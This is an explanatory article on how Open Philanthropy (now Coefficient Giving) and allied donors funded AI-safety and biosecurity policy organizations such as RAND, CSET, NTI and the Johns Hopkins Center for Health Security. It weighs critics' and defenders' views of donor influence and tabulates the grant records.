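# Shared philanthropic funding of AI-safety and biosecurity policy organizations

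## The donors, the organizations and the question in dispute

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker in San Francisco. Since about 2015 it has funded research and policy work on extreme disease outbreaks, natural or man-made, and on advanced artificial intelligence, both of which its staff consider possible causes of global catastrophe. Most of its money comes from a married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and some of that money has gone to organizations that advise the US government.

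By 2023, AI safety and biosecurity overlapped in the concern that AI would help people make biological weapons, and President Biden acted on that concern in an executive order on AI that October. Critics say the couple's money created the concern. Defenders respond that the money went to people who already had it, with good reason.

### Who gives the money, and how it travels

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, which he ran until 2025. Tuna was a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. In 2011 they founded Good Ventures, the foundation through which they intend to give away the vast majority of their wealth. In *Our Story*, they say they have given more than $5 billion so far. Global health has received the largest share, ahead of biosecurity and AI. A late-2025 profile in Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the foundation's holdings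 at roughly another $10 billion.

Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so it relies on others to find grants. At the start, this was done by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities. Coefficient Giving's *Our History* says that GiveWell and the couple behind Good Ventures set up GiveWell Labs in 2011 to work out what a donor with millions or billions of dollars should fund. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017.

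The legal form Open Philanthropy took when it became independent affects how its grants can be traced. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded GiveWell and led the project, explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017) that the new body would be a limited liability company. The company employs the staff and recommends grants, which Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity from which a donor directs gifts) generally pays. An "Open Philanthropy grant" and a "Good Ventures grant" are therefore usually the same gift. The company does not file the tax forms that non-profits file, though the non-profits that pay the grants still do. Tuna and Moskovitz both sat on its five-member board with Karnofsky, Alexander Berger and GiveWell's Elie Hassenfeld, so the donors helped to oversee the people who advised them.

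A few allied donors also give to both biosecurity and AI, with aims similar to the couple's. One is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest backer is the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn.

These donors all draw on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. One part of the movement concentrates on proven help for poor people now, while another prioritizes preventing global catastrophes, often because of the harm they would do to future generations. Tuna told Forbes India that she would rather stress the ideas than the label.

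### Why biosecurity and AI

In its early years, the grantmaker published nearly all of its thinking, including its reasons for this choice. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) defined global catastrophic risks as those bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse. Berger, now chief executive, sorted the candidates by importance, how little attention others paid them, and how much a donor could do.

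Natural hazards dropped out of consideration early. Our species is several hundred thousand years old. If it had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction in every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving thirty such periods would have been 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. Asteroids and volcanoes are therefore probably not a large threat to human survival. The same argument does not apply to new technologies, because they have no long track record.

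Biosecurity came first on Berger's list. It combined a credible present danger, chiefly pandemic influenza, with a more speculative one from future biotechnology. The US government was spending about $5 billion a year on it, but he knew of only one American foundation working on it. He saw an opportunity because private money might influence a much larger amount of public money. Berger thus openly included influence on government in the case for the programme before it existed.

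The staff disagreed about AI, which came third, behind research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention to cool the climate). Most academic AI researchers did not then regard powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and Berger was inclined to defer to them. Karnofsky added a note to the same post saying he rated AI a good deal higher.

The staff said that a conference partly changed their minds. In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, brought AI researchers together. An open letter and $10 million from Elon Musk followed. Open Philanthropy (2015) took the letter as a sign that a wide range of experts saw real risks on which useful work could begin. Biosecurity still ranked first, and the staff thought it complex enough to need a specialist. In September GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) reported that AI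 had moved up and that the search for a biosecurity specialist was continuing. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* recorded that a candidate had accepted the biosecurity post and that a possible AI specialist had started a trial period. By March 2016 Open Philanthropy's *Global catastrophic risks* (2016) listed biosecurity and AI as the two focus areas under that heading.

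These early documents do not link biosecurity with AI. They discuss biosecurity in terms of pandemics, bioterrorism and dangerous laboratory research, and AI in terms of misuse and machines that might escape control. Karnofsky came nearest to a link in 2016, when he wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI might speed the development of "one or more enormously powerful technologies" that terrorists or authoritarians could then use. But his passage on misuse does not name a biological weapon, and he warned against letting misuse scenarios dominate. A year later, in a talk to effective altruists about biosecurity, his colleague Claire Zabel set out how biological risks differ from those of AI (transcript in Zabel 2017). This counts somewhat against the idea that the grantmaker built the two programmes in order to join them, but it is weak evidence about what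 the staff wanted by 2023, when the technology looked very different.

### The change of name

Coefficient Giving announced its new name on 18 November 2025 and presented it as a move from one main donor to many. For most of its history, the organization had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). It had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, and it turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

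The outside money has gone mostly to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and the partnership with Good Ventures continues. So the couple's money probably matters about as much to biosecurity and AI policy as it did before.

The change makes the grants harder for outsiders to follow, though, because each fund now shows its own featured grants, while one central database used to hold them all. The organization also says that its early practice, which included publishing notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, "didn't scale well" as it grew. The public record of its reasoning is therefore fullest for the years before the debate about AI and biological weapons began.

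### Four organizations

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a biosecurity organization that does policy research on epidemics and biological attacks. It began that work in 1998 and was part of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center for some years. Good Ventures' *CHS — Biosecurity, Global Health Security, Global Catastrophic Risks (2019)* dates Open Philanthropy's earlier support to October 2016 and January 2017. By then, Open Philanthropy already considered the center the preeminent US think tank in the field.

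The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a Washington non-profit that former senator Sam Nunn and broadcaster Ted Turner founded in 2001 to reduce nuclear, biological and chemical dangers. Its biosecurity programme also belongs to the first field. Open Philanthropy grants in October 2017 and July 2018 helped NTI start new work on the most extreme biological risks. NTI's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* describes part of that work as persuading governments and other funders to prioritize those risks.

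RAND is a non-profit research corporation, independent since 1948, that does much of its work for the US armed forces and other federal agencies. It works on both AI safety and biosecurity policy, and its researchers were writing about AI as early as the 1950s. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an essay from late 2020, lists a grant to RAND that year for work by the researcher Andrew Lohn, and RAND later received much larger gifts.

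The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University that advises policymakers on how AI and other new technologies affect national security. It works mainly on AI and does less work on biotechnology. CSET opened in 2019, and the same essay lists an Open Philanthropy grant to it that year.

These dates limit how far the simplest version of the criticism can apply. Johns Hopkins and NTI had each worked on biological threats for about fifteen years or more before Open Philanthropy funded them, and RAND is older than either donor. CSET, however, has had Open Philanthropy's funding since its first year. That shows the donor's role in founding CSET, but not whether the donor was the source of its staff's beliefs.

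### The threat and its vocabulary

A global catastrophic biological risk is the risk of a biological event, natural or deliberate, severe enough to do lasting harm on a world scale. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security announced a formal definition in July 2017 (*Center for Health Security publishes first working definition*, 2017). *For the Good of the Globe*, a later paper on the duties of states, quotes the core of that definition, a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together could not control. NTI's Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) use a different threshold in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, requiring severe damage to human civilization, possibly enough to threaten its survival. An Open Philanthropy programme officer used similar wording in a talk, EA Global's *Open Philanthropy Project biosecurity update* (2018),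 and said that the grantmaker pursued biosecurity for the sake of the long-term future.

The AI-bio threat account applies this concern to AI. Making a biological weapon takes knowledge and laboratory skill that few people have. A general chatbot might supply some of this to people without training, so that more of them could try. Biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes, might help experts make something worse than nature has produced. Testing the first claim means measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources, such as internet search. On this account, governments should have developers test for uplift and should also guard the step where a digital design becomes physical material. Synthesis screening guards that step by having companies that make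 DNA or RNA to order check each order and customer for signs of danger.

### Created, strengthened or followed

The dispute is over whether shared money created the concern in Washington about AI and biological weapons, strengthened a concern that already existed, or only followed it. If the money created the concern, officials without the grants would have had little reason to connect AI with biological weapons. If it strengthened the concern, they would have made the connection anyway, but later, or with less staff and worse research behind it. If it only followed, policy would look much the same without the grants.

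Open Philanthropy's own favourite example shows how hard it can be to choose the right word for a funder's effect on policy. The 2020 essay on AI governance opens with the end of the Soviet Union, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on loose nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and his colleagues wrote its report, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Nunn and Lugar. Nunn later spoke of its "astounding effect". Within the year the two senators had introduced the bill that paid to dismantle Soviet weapons. But in the essay's footnotes, Carter recalls that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. "Strengthened" fits this case best, given both men's accounts, because the weapons were real regardless of who paid for the report, and the report still seems to have mattered.

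Agreement between a donor and its grantees does not show whether the money influenced them, because the agreement could have arisen in three ways. The donor may have picked people who already agreed (selection), the money may have changed what they said or worked on (influence), or both sides may have reached the same view independently of the grant, by reading the same papers or moving in the same circles. Suppose a foundation funds ten experts and all ten share its view of a threat. Someone who looks only at their current views cannot tell whether they held that view before they were funded or had no opinion until the grant led them to adopt it. Even if the donor only selects people who already agree, it still affects the debate by deciding which of them can afford offices and staff.

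The definition of global catastrophic biological risk is a small example of the dispute. Open Philanthropy's January 2017 grant to Johns Hopkins paid in part for an initiative on catastrophic risks from pandemic pathogens, and the centre published its definition six months later. The grant plausibly led the centre to give more attention to the most extreme risks. It is less clear whether it changed anyone's opinion, because the centre's staff had studied biological attacks since the 1990s and may have welcomed funding for work on the worst case. Open Philanthropy says that it funds useful work on AI governance whether or not the grantee is interested in its own long-run concerns, so even a grantee's agreement with those concerns has to be checked.

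Several kinds of evidence can be more informative than agreement. Grant records give dates and purposes, which show whether a view came before the money. Careers and fellowships show who moved between donor, think tank and government. Meetings and reports show where people first described the threat in common terms, and research results show whether funded scholars publish findings that conflict with the donor's fears. Policy texts allow a comparison between what grantees recommended and what officials adopted. Insiders can testify to pressure or its absence, though they have reputations to protect. If organizations that these donors do not fund reached the same view independently, the case that money created it is much weaker, but independence is hard to establish when their staff may have learned of the threat from reports that Open Philanthropy paid for.

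## How a shared donor could produce a shared view

In 2023, while Congress and the White House were working on rules for AI, Politico published two long articles about Open Philanthropy's money in Washington. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* came out in October and *DC vs. Silicon Valley* in December. Together they contain many of the arguments that critics and defenders still use.

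### The critics

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, fears that lawmakers preoccupied with the donors' concerns about existential dangers will adopt the wrong policies and neglect the problems of AI systems already in use, which show bias, spread misinformation and weaken privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, shares her fear. He told Politico in October that Congress has little patience for technology and may act once and then stop paying attention, which would leave the two sets of problems competing for its attention. Representative Ted Lieu gave them some support. He thought the people warning of catastrophe were sincere, but noticed that very few of them asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

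RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, denied there is a conflict, on the grounds that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other harms at the same time. A think tank can do both because it can hire more analysts with a new grant, but it is less clear that a Senate committee can, since it has a limited number of hearings. The argument about attention therefore applies more strongly to the donors' effect on Congress than to their effect on research.

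Biosecurity researchers have complained about large donors' influence on their field. In *Ignore Bill Gates* (2017), the scholar Filippa Lentzos objected to Gates's warnings about bioterrorism. She wrote that earlier bursts of interest had followed actual incidents, such as the anthrax letters of 2001, whereas this one was prompted by a philanthropist. She later complained that Open Philanthropy's money was drawing experienced researchers towards the least likely disasters.

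In December, more than half a dozen sceptical AI and biosecurity researchers told Politico much the same. One said that Washington had skipped the research into whether there is a risk at all. Several stayed anonymous because they feared losing money from Open Philanthropy or groups close to it. Nancy Connell, who had worked at the Johns Hopkins center, spoke under her own name. Anonymous testimony is hard to check, but if these researchers were afraid to speak, their fear is some evidence of the pressure they described.

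One donor can have a lot of influence in biosecurity because, as Berger noticed in 2014, hardly any other foundation paid for work on it. The couple's grants are small next to federal spending on the field. But the critics worry mostly about think tanks, and a think tank that wants private money for a report on engineered pandemics has few other places to ask.

Other critics focus on who gains from the resulting rules. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Raji said that only a few companies could cope with such a regime, so it would entrench them. Supporters of open models, which anyone can download and run, had a similar worry about limits on releasing them. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, said that open-source developers suspected "a cabal to kill open-source AI". IBM has its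 own interest, since it and Meta launched a consortium to promote open-source AI in December 2023.

Republicans have since made the same accusation. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that large AI companies were pursuing an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the Biden administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He named Moskovitz, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the conservative campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, likens AI-safety experts to the specialists who fought disinformation on social media. It describes both groups as partisans who pose as neutral to oversee an industry.

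Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied in 2023 that rules for the most advanced models would burden only companies with vast resources, and so would help start-ups. Politico reported that many AI experts disagreed. Much depends on which developers the rule covers. A licence that every developer needs is hardest on small firms, while a rule that applies only above a high threshold spares them, at least until they grow large enough to compete with the leaders.

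Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners", which also counts against the charge. More recently, the blogger thezvi argued in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies hoping to profit from public fear would not discourage their own staff from talking about extinction. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, since a company might want regulation and still dislike employees who speak without permission.

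The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told Politico that many effective altruists think a few closely watched developers are safer than many, so they are not eager to reduce concentration in the industry. This version of the charge seems more plausible than a plot to protect investments. Defenders of the donors often try to show that they are sincere, but sincere donors could still support policies that harm competition.

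### The defenders

Berger told Politico that people were wrong to treat Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophes as a dismissal of other research. He said that data on catastrophes that have not happened will always be scarce, and that critics had called the group's work on pandemics speculative until COVID arrived. He added that experts disagree about AI and that Open Philanthropy did not want to hide this. COVID shows that a risk can be real even when there is little data on it, but it does not help much in deciding which other such risks are real.

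Levine responded to the charge that the donor buys agreement by saying that many of its grantees in AI policy do not particularly share its concern about catastrophes. Examples are easy to find. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that neither effective altruism nor the opposing movement to speed up AI was "particularly helpful" for policy. Steph Batalis of CSET pointed out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people with the skill to make a biological weapon do not necessarily want to use one. These cases show that researchers at funded institutions can express doubts in public, but two are too few to show how common such doubts are or whether less prominent colleagues feel as free to express them.

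The grantees also cite rules meant to protect their independence. RAND says strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its analysis. CSET says it alone decides what to research and recommend. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that has also received Open Philanthropy grants, says it takes no institutional positions and accepts money from a broad range of sources. Such rules are a reasonable defence against a donor who wants to dictate a conclusion, but they do less to limit a donor's influence through funding one subject over another, or funding researchers who would have reached that conclusion anyway.

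Defenders add that the money helps make up for a shortage of experts in government. Remco Zwetsloot runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in government and think tanks. He said that government offices would ideally have their own permanent experts, in part so that corporate lobbyists did not overpower them. Critics accept that there is a shortage. It may have worsened in biosecurity, a field for which no single agency has ever been responsible, since The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) has reported cuts to federal biodefence staff. Officials welcome outside help because of the shortage, which also makes the helpers' views matter more, because an office without its own biologist is poorly placed to question a visiting one.

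Some allies outside the network credit the donors with foresight. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, said that groups like Open Philanthropy began building a policy network nearly ten years earlier, when AI "wasn't on anyone's radar". Critics cite the same early start as proof of infiltration. Both descriptions fit a donor who saw a problem coming and prepared to shape the response, so the early start doesn't show which is right.

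Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, goes further and gives the donors little credit or blame. He told VentureBeat that officials were working on AI, and tracking its risks, long before effective altruists arrived. His company, Gladstone AI, has taken no philanthropic money, but it offers AI testing to government, which gives it a commercial reason to stress the risks. He was also talking about AI in general, so his remarks do not show that anyone at the Pentagon was worried about chatbots and pathogens.

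### Four mechanisms

Critics often say that the money "shaped" or "skewed" the debate without explaining how. It could have done so in at least four ways, each of which would leave somewhat different evidence. A donor can select people who already agree, give others an incentive to agree, pay for staff in the places where officials make policy, or pay for so much repetition that listeners come to take the idea for granted.

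Selection can produce a shared view without anyone being dishonest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes "industrial selection", in which companies fund scientists whose views and methods already suit them and otherwise leave them alone. Those scientists then publish more, which shifts the field's output. A foundation with no product to sell can do the same, and Open Philanthropy did so deliberately in at least one programme. In the 2018 talk to EA Global, its programme officer described paying for graduate study and internships to bring people who were "value aligned" with its view into biosecurity.

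If selection explains most of the agreement, grantees probably wrote about the threat before their first grant, and a group that lost its grant would publish less but keep the same view.

When people say that money corrupts research, they usually have incentives in mind. Incentives can work without a bribe or even an instruction. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes that even small favours create a wish to reciprocate, which biases behaviour. Researchers who will need another grant next year can also guess what the donor would like to read. If incentives produced the shared view, the threat should appear in a group's work around the time of its first grant, or grow from a side topic into a main one, and the group's language should move closer to the donor's.

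The effect should also be greater where the donor provides more of the budget. RAND gets over half its money from the federal government, according to Foundation for Freedom Online, while Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's, according to Politico in 2023. CSET should therefore be more exposed than RAND. It is also harder to test, because it did not exist before the grants and so has no earlier work to compare.

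Incentive is hard to detect for two reasons. An organization can change its emphasis before it applies for a grant, so finding the concern in its earlier work does not quite prove selection. Researchers can also respond to an incentive by leaving something out, and there is no record of the sceptical papers they decided not to write. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) warns that if competition for grants makes a community's views more alike, its members become more prone to confirmation bias and to blind spots that a more diverse group would probably correct. Grant databases are little help in detecting incentive, and testimony from people who worked at the organizations may be the only direct evidence.

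The donor can affect an office through staffing, even if the office never receives a grant. A fellow whose salary is paid from elsewhere works in a senator's office, answers questions that nobody else there can answer, and drafts memos. Venkatasubramanian called this "planting various people in various places" and compared it with the network that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had built in Washington. He thought recruiting students mattered too, because views formed early tend to last.

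If staffing spreads a concern, an office should take it up soon after a fellow arrives and perhaps lose interest after the fellow leaves. The same names should also recur in think-tank reports and on committee staffs. But a senator who already worries about pandemics is more likely to want a biosecurity fellow, which would produce the same timing. Open Philanthropy is also not the only outside funder. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that companies including Google and Microsoft help pay the salaries of AI staff in Congress through a science non-profit. A fair test would compare offices that had these company-funded fellows with offices that had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy.

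Repetition can persuade an audience without changing the grantees. One researcher told Politico that lawmakers were coming to accept existential risk from AI because the message was "constantly in your face". A lawmaker who hears the same warning from three think tanks may reasonably treat it as three separate judgements, but it is weaker evidence than that if the three share a donor and rely on the same experiment. Signs of repetition would include reports that cite one another and lead back to a few original studies, and officials who refer to what "experts" think but cannot name a finding.

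People who already agree and follow each other online would spread the same message without anyone coordinating them. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and posted a public warning about superintelligence. *Follow the Power*, from the partisan newsletter amuse, traced who shared the post first. Two of the first three people worked for organizations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports. The newsletter acknowledges that no document shows Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer, directing anyone to share it.

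Repetition also seems to have limits. The researcher who complained of it said that frightening talk holds a policymaker's interest for only about two meetings unless the visitor brings something to do. If so, repeated warnings about biological weapons should have had more effect than repeated warnings about machines that escape control, because synthesis screening is a specific measure that an official can ask for.

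### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows why these mechanisms are easy to confuse. Suppose 10 of 40 policy organizations share a certain concern, and a donor with the same concern funds 12 of the 40.

Under selection, the donor finds and funds all 10 organizations that share its concern, plus 2 others that do good work on something else, and nobody changes their mind. Under influence, the donor picks 12 organizations at random. A quarter of all the organizations hold the concern, so the 12 would include 3 of them on average. Then 7 of the other 9 grantees adopt the donor's view.

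| | Selection | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Grantees that hold the concern after the grants | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| The same grantees before the grants | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Unfunded organizations that hold it | 0 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
| All organizations that hold it after the grants | 10 of 40 | 17 of 40 |

In both cases, a reporter who surveyed the grantees would find that 10 of the 12 agree with their donor. The reporter could tell the cases apart only by learning what the grantees believed before they were funded, or by counting views across the whole field.

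The existence of unfunded organizations that share the concern shows that the donor did not invent it, but the donor may still have persuaded some of the organizations it funded. In the example, the influence case is the one in which 7 unfunded organizations share the concern, because a donor who picks at random misses most of those that already agreed.

Now suppose that each of the 40 organizations used to publish one report a year, so that 10 reports, or 25 per cent, expressed the concern. Under selection, the grants allow each of the 12 grantees to publish three a year. The grantees now produce 36 reports and the other 28 organizations still produce 28, for a total of 64. The 10 grantees that hold the concern produce 30 of these, or 47 per cent. The concern's share of the reports has nearly doubled, although no organization has changed its view.

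A congressional aide who reads the reports could easily mistake this for a change of expert opinion. If the donor converted organizations to its view without increasing their output, the figure would be 17 reports in 40, or about 43 per cent, which would look almost the same to the aide. If the donor converted 7 organizations and also tripled its grantees' output, the figure would be 37 in 64, or 58 per cent.

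In real cases, a donor usually both selects and influences its grantees, and people within an organization disagree with each other. Outside events also change minds. If a striking new experiment had persuaded the 7 converts, it should have persuaded some of the unfunded organizations at about the same time, so it helps to know whether grantees changed their views more than similar organizations without grants.

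Selection is fairly reassuring to someone who wants to know whether the experts mean what they say, but much less so to Venkatasubramanian, who complains that a few rich people decide what Congress hears about.

### The grantmaker's case for more donors

Open Philanthropy has itself said that it matters who pays for policy work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) appeared a month before the organization changed its name from Open Philanthropy. According to an Open Philanthropy newsletter (2025), Berger and Liz Givens, the director of partnerships, wrote it. They wrote that money is less interchangeable in policy than in work such as delivering services, because a group's sources of funding affect its "positioning and influence". A conservative group does better with recognizably conservative donors, and a group that works on European policy with European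 ones.

They also acknowledged that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures supply a large share of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that other donors could correct their blind spots, such as their slowness to expand funding for technical safety research. Many of their top grantees want to get only a minority of their income from any single source. They pointed out that this creates a kind of matching. If a group will take at most half its budget from Good Ventures, each new dollar from another donor allows it to accept another dollar from Good Ventures. If the limit were a third, each new dollar would allow it to accept another 50 cents.

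This was an appeal to rich people for money, so its authors had a strong reason to stress the need for new donors. They also described how funding affects a group's standing with the people it wants to persuade, and did not say that it changes what the group's researchers conclude. Still, their argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that funding is irrelevant once a think tank has good rules on independence. If grantees themselves want to limit their dependence on one donor, critics are not unreasonable to worry about it.

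More donors would not necessarily mean more varied advice. The grantmaker's partnerships team advises over 20 individual donors to AI safety and offers to build portfolios of grants for them, so some of the new money will follow the same staff's judgement. The staff also welcome advisers who work independently of them, such as Longview Philanthropy. Because of the matching effect, a new donor can lead Good Ventures to give a group more dollars even as Good Ventures' share of the group's budget falls.

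The political range of the grants may widen too. The 2025 article said that some conservative groups might not be a good fit for Good Ventures, but Berger has also written on the Effective Altruism Forum that the foundation is open, case by case, to a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. Conservatives may not welcome such grants. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that some allies of President Trump suspected Humans First, a conservative campaign that effective altruists had helped start, of being "astroturf", a front for big donors posing as a popular movement.

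Anton Leicht, who is sympathetic to AI safety, thinks the number of donors is only part of the problem. In *The Flood* (2026), he writes that employees of AI companies will soon have fortunes to give away, but that Washington has only a handful of AI-safety advocacy organizations. He says most of them share the same narrow ideas about tactics and have every incentive to guard their position. Unless someone builds other organizations first, he expects the new donors either to give heavily to the existing few and provoke a backlash, or to hold off altogether.

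## What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures have published pages about individual grants, usually with the amount, date, purpose and the programme that recommended the grant. The table below lists the main grants to Johns Hopkins, NTI, CSET and RAND. Where Open Philanthropy named the staff member who investigated or recommended a grant, the name is in brackets.

| Organization | Date | Amount | Purpose | Programme |
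|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | January 2017 | $16M over three years | General support, with about a third for catastrophic risks | Biosecurity (Yassif) |
| Johns Hopkins | 2019 | About $20M | Health security and catastrophic risks | Biosecurity |
| Johns Hopkins | After February 2020 | $3.9M over three years | Doctoral programme and scholarships | Biosecurity |
| Johns Hopkins | 2023 | $10M over three years | Biosecurity work | Biosecurity |
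| NTI | October 2017 | $6M over three years | Expansion of its biosecurity programme | Biosecurity (Yassif) |
| NTI | 2018 | $1.9M over three years | Projects on catastrophic biological risks | Biosecurity |
| NTI | February 2020 | $8M over three years | Biosecurity programme | Biosecurity (Snyder-Beattie) |
| NTI | May 2020 | $0.5M | COVID-19 work | Biosecurity |
| NTI | December 2021 | $1.25M over two years | Catastrophic biological risks | Biosecurity |
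| NTI | 2023 | $7.8M over three years | Gene synthesis safeguards, the ban on biological weapons, training | Biosecurity |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55M over five years | Launch of the centre | AI (Muehlhauser) |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8M | General support | AI |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9M over three years | General support | AI (Muehlhauser) |
| CSET | After August 2021 | $3.3M over three years | Study of risky biological research | Biosecurity (Snyder-Beattie) |
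| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5M | Technology policy training and a research fund | AI (Muehlhauser) |
| RAND | May 2023 | $14M | Biosecurity research and training | Biosecurity (Snyder-Beattie) |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5M | Emerging technology | AI |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5M | Technology policy training and a research fund | AI (Muehlhauser) |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6M | Technology and Security Policy Center | AI (Levin) |
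| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5M | Training, graduate school, China research, research fund | AI (Muehlhauser) |

These gifts total about $222 million. The AI programme recommended about $129 million of that, all for CSET and RAND. The biosecurity programme recommended the other $93 million or so, including all the gifts in the table to Johns Hopkins and NTI.

The list leaves out the first grant to Johns Hopkins, in October 2016, and one to NTI in November 2018. The December 2021 entry comes from the *Nuclear Threat Initiative* page on Longterm Wiki, a website that republishes the grantmaker's data. The entry is marked there as having failed its source check, so it is less certain than the others.

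### Why published totals disagree

Open Philanthropy sometimes changed the amount of a grant after announcing it. It listed its February 2020 grant to NTI at $8 million and noted that it had updated the figure in August 2020 and January 2021. Good Ventures lists the same grant, with the same two updates, at $7,000,045. Another fund may have paid the difference, since Good Ventures does not pay every grant that Open Philanthropy recommends, but neither organization explains the discrepancy.

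The figures for RAND's biosecurity gift conflict, probably because the donor similarly enlarged it after Politico looked it up. Politico reported in October 2023 that RAND had received $10 million in May. Open Philanthropy later listed the gift as $14 million, and Good Ventures still listed that amount in November 2025. Neither funder's page mentions an update, however, and the amount could have risen again since, so $14 million is best treated as a minimum.

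Open Philanthropy's three 2023 gifts to RAND total $30 million at their later values. The extra $4 million included in that total matters mainly because of its timing. If it was added after Biden's executive order at the end of October 2023, Open Philanthropy had committed about $26 million by the time of the order.

In 2021, CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, bringing the total to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $38.92 million that August and listed a separate biosecurity project at $3.33 million. Together these come to $42.25 million, so the announced $42 million almost certainly includes the biosecurity project. Adding all three numbers would count about $42 million twice.

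Critics have also omitted some grants. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to ask about RAND's part in the executive order. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cited $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023 for work on AI risks. That figure matches the April and October gifts but omits the biosecurity one, although biological weapons were a large part of the case for regulating AI. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The grants don't support that description, because Good Ventures pays for most of them and Open Philanthropy itself gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, as Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

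### Grants that changed what biosecurity groups worked on

Open Philanthropy explained its early grants at length, and those explanations are better evidence of its intentions than the amounts are. In Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), staff wrote that hardly anyone had recently worked on biological risks at the scale of a global catastrophe, and that few groups did independent policy research on biosecurity of any kind.

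The donor admired the earlier work of the Johns Hopkins centre, which had studied biological attacks for years. The work the donor valued most included Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state during a smallpox attack. It also included a 2015 survey that gave no simple support to alarm, because experts disagreed considerably about how likely a bioterrorist attack was.

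Open Philanthropy's staff noticed that the centre "does not seem to prioritize" global catastrophic risks as highly as they did. This did not worry them much, because the centre was interested in the subject and open to their advice, and they planned to settle priorities with it. The centre planned to put about a third of its total funding and staff time into catastrophic risks. The grant page is good evidence that Open Philanthropy expected to affect which subjects the centre studied, not only to help people who already shared its priorities.

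Judging by the budget, most of this seems to have been additional work. Staff expected the grant to raise the centre's yearly spending from $5.3 million to about $8 million. The increase was about a third of the new total, so the centre could add the new work and keep its general work on epidemics at roughly its old size. It did plan to drop some existing projects that its staff considered less important.

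The first large grant to NTI had a similar rationale. In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it was particularly confident in Elizabeth Cameron, who had just joined NTI to run its biosecurity programme after working on biodefence at the White House. The $6 million was for projects in China, work on international norms for dual-use research (research that can do harm as well as good) and work on disease surveillance, with $750,000 set aside for ideas that came up later. Staff expected NTI to engage moderately with preventing catastrophes over the three years, but not to share their "degree of focus" on it.

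Later grants focused more directly on catastrophic risks. NTI announced that the $1.9 million grant would expand its work to reduce global catastrophic biological risks, and that Jaime Yassif, who had assessed NTI for Open Philanthropy the year before, would join to carry out the projects. By 2023, Open Philanthropy was describing an entire $7.8 million grant as support for reducing those risks, partly through safeguards on gene synthesis. NTI's funded work seems to have moved towards the donor's main interest over six years.

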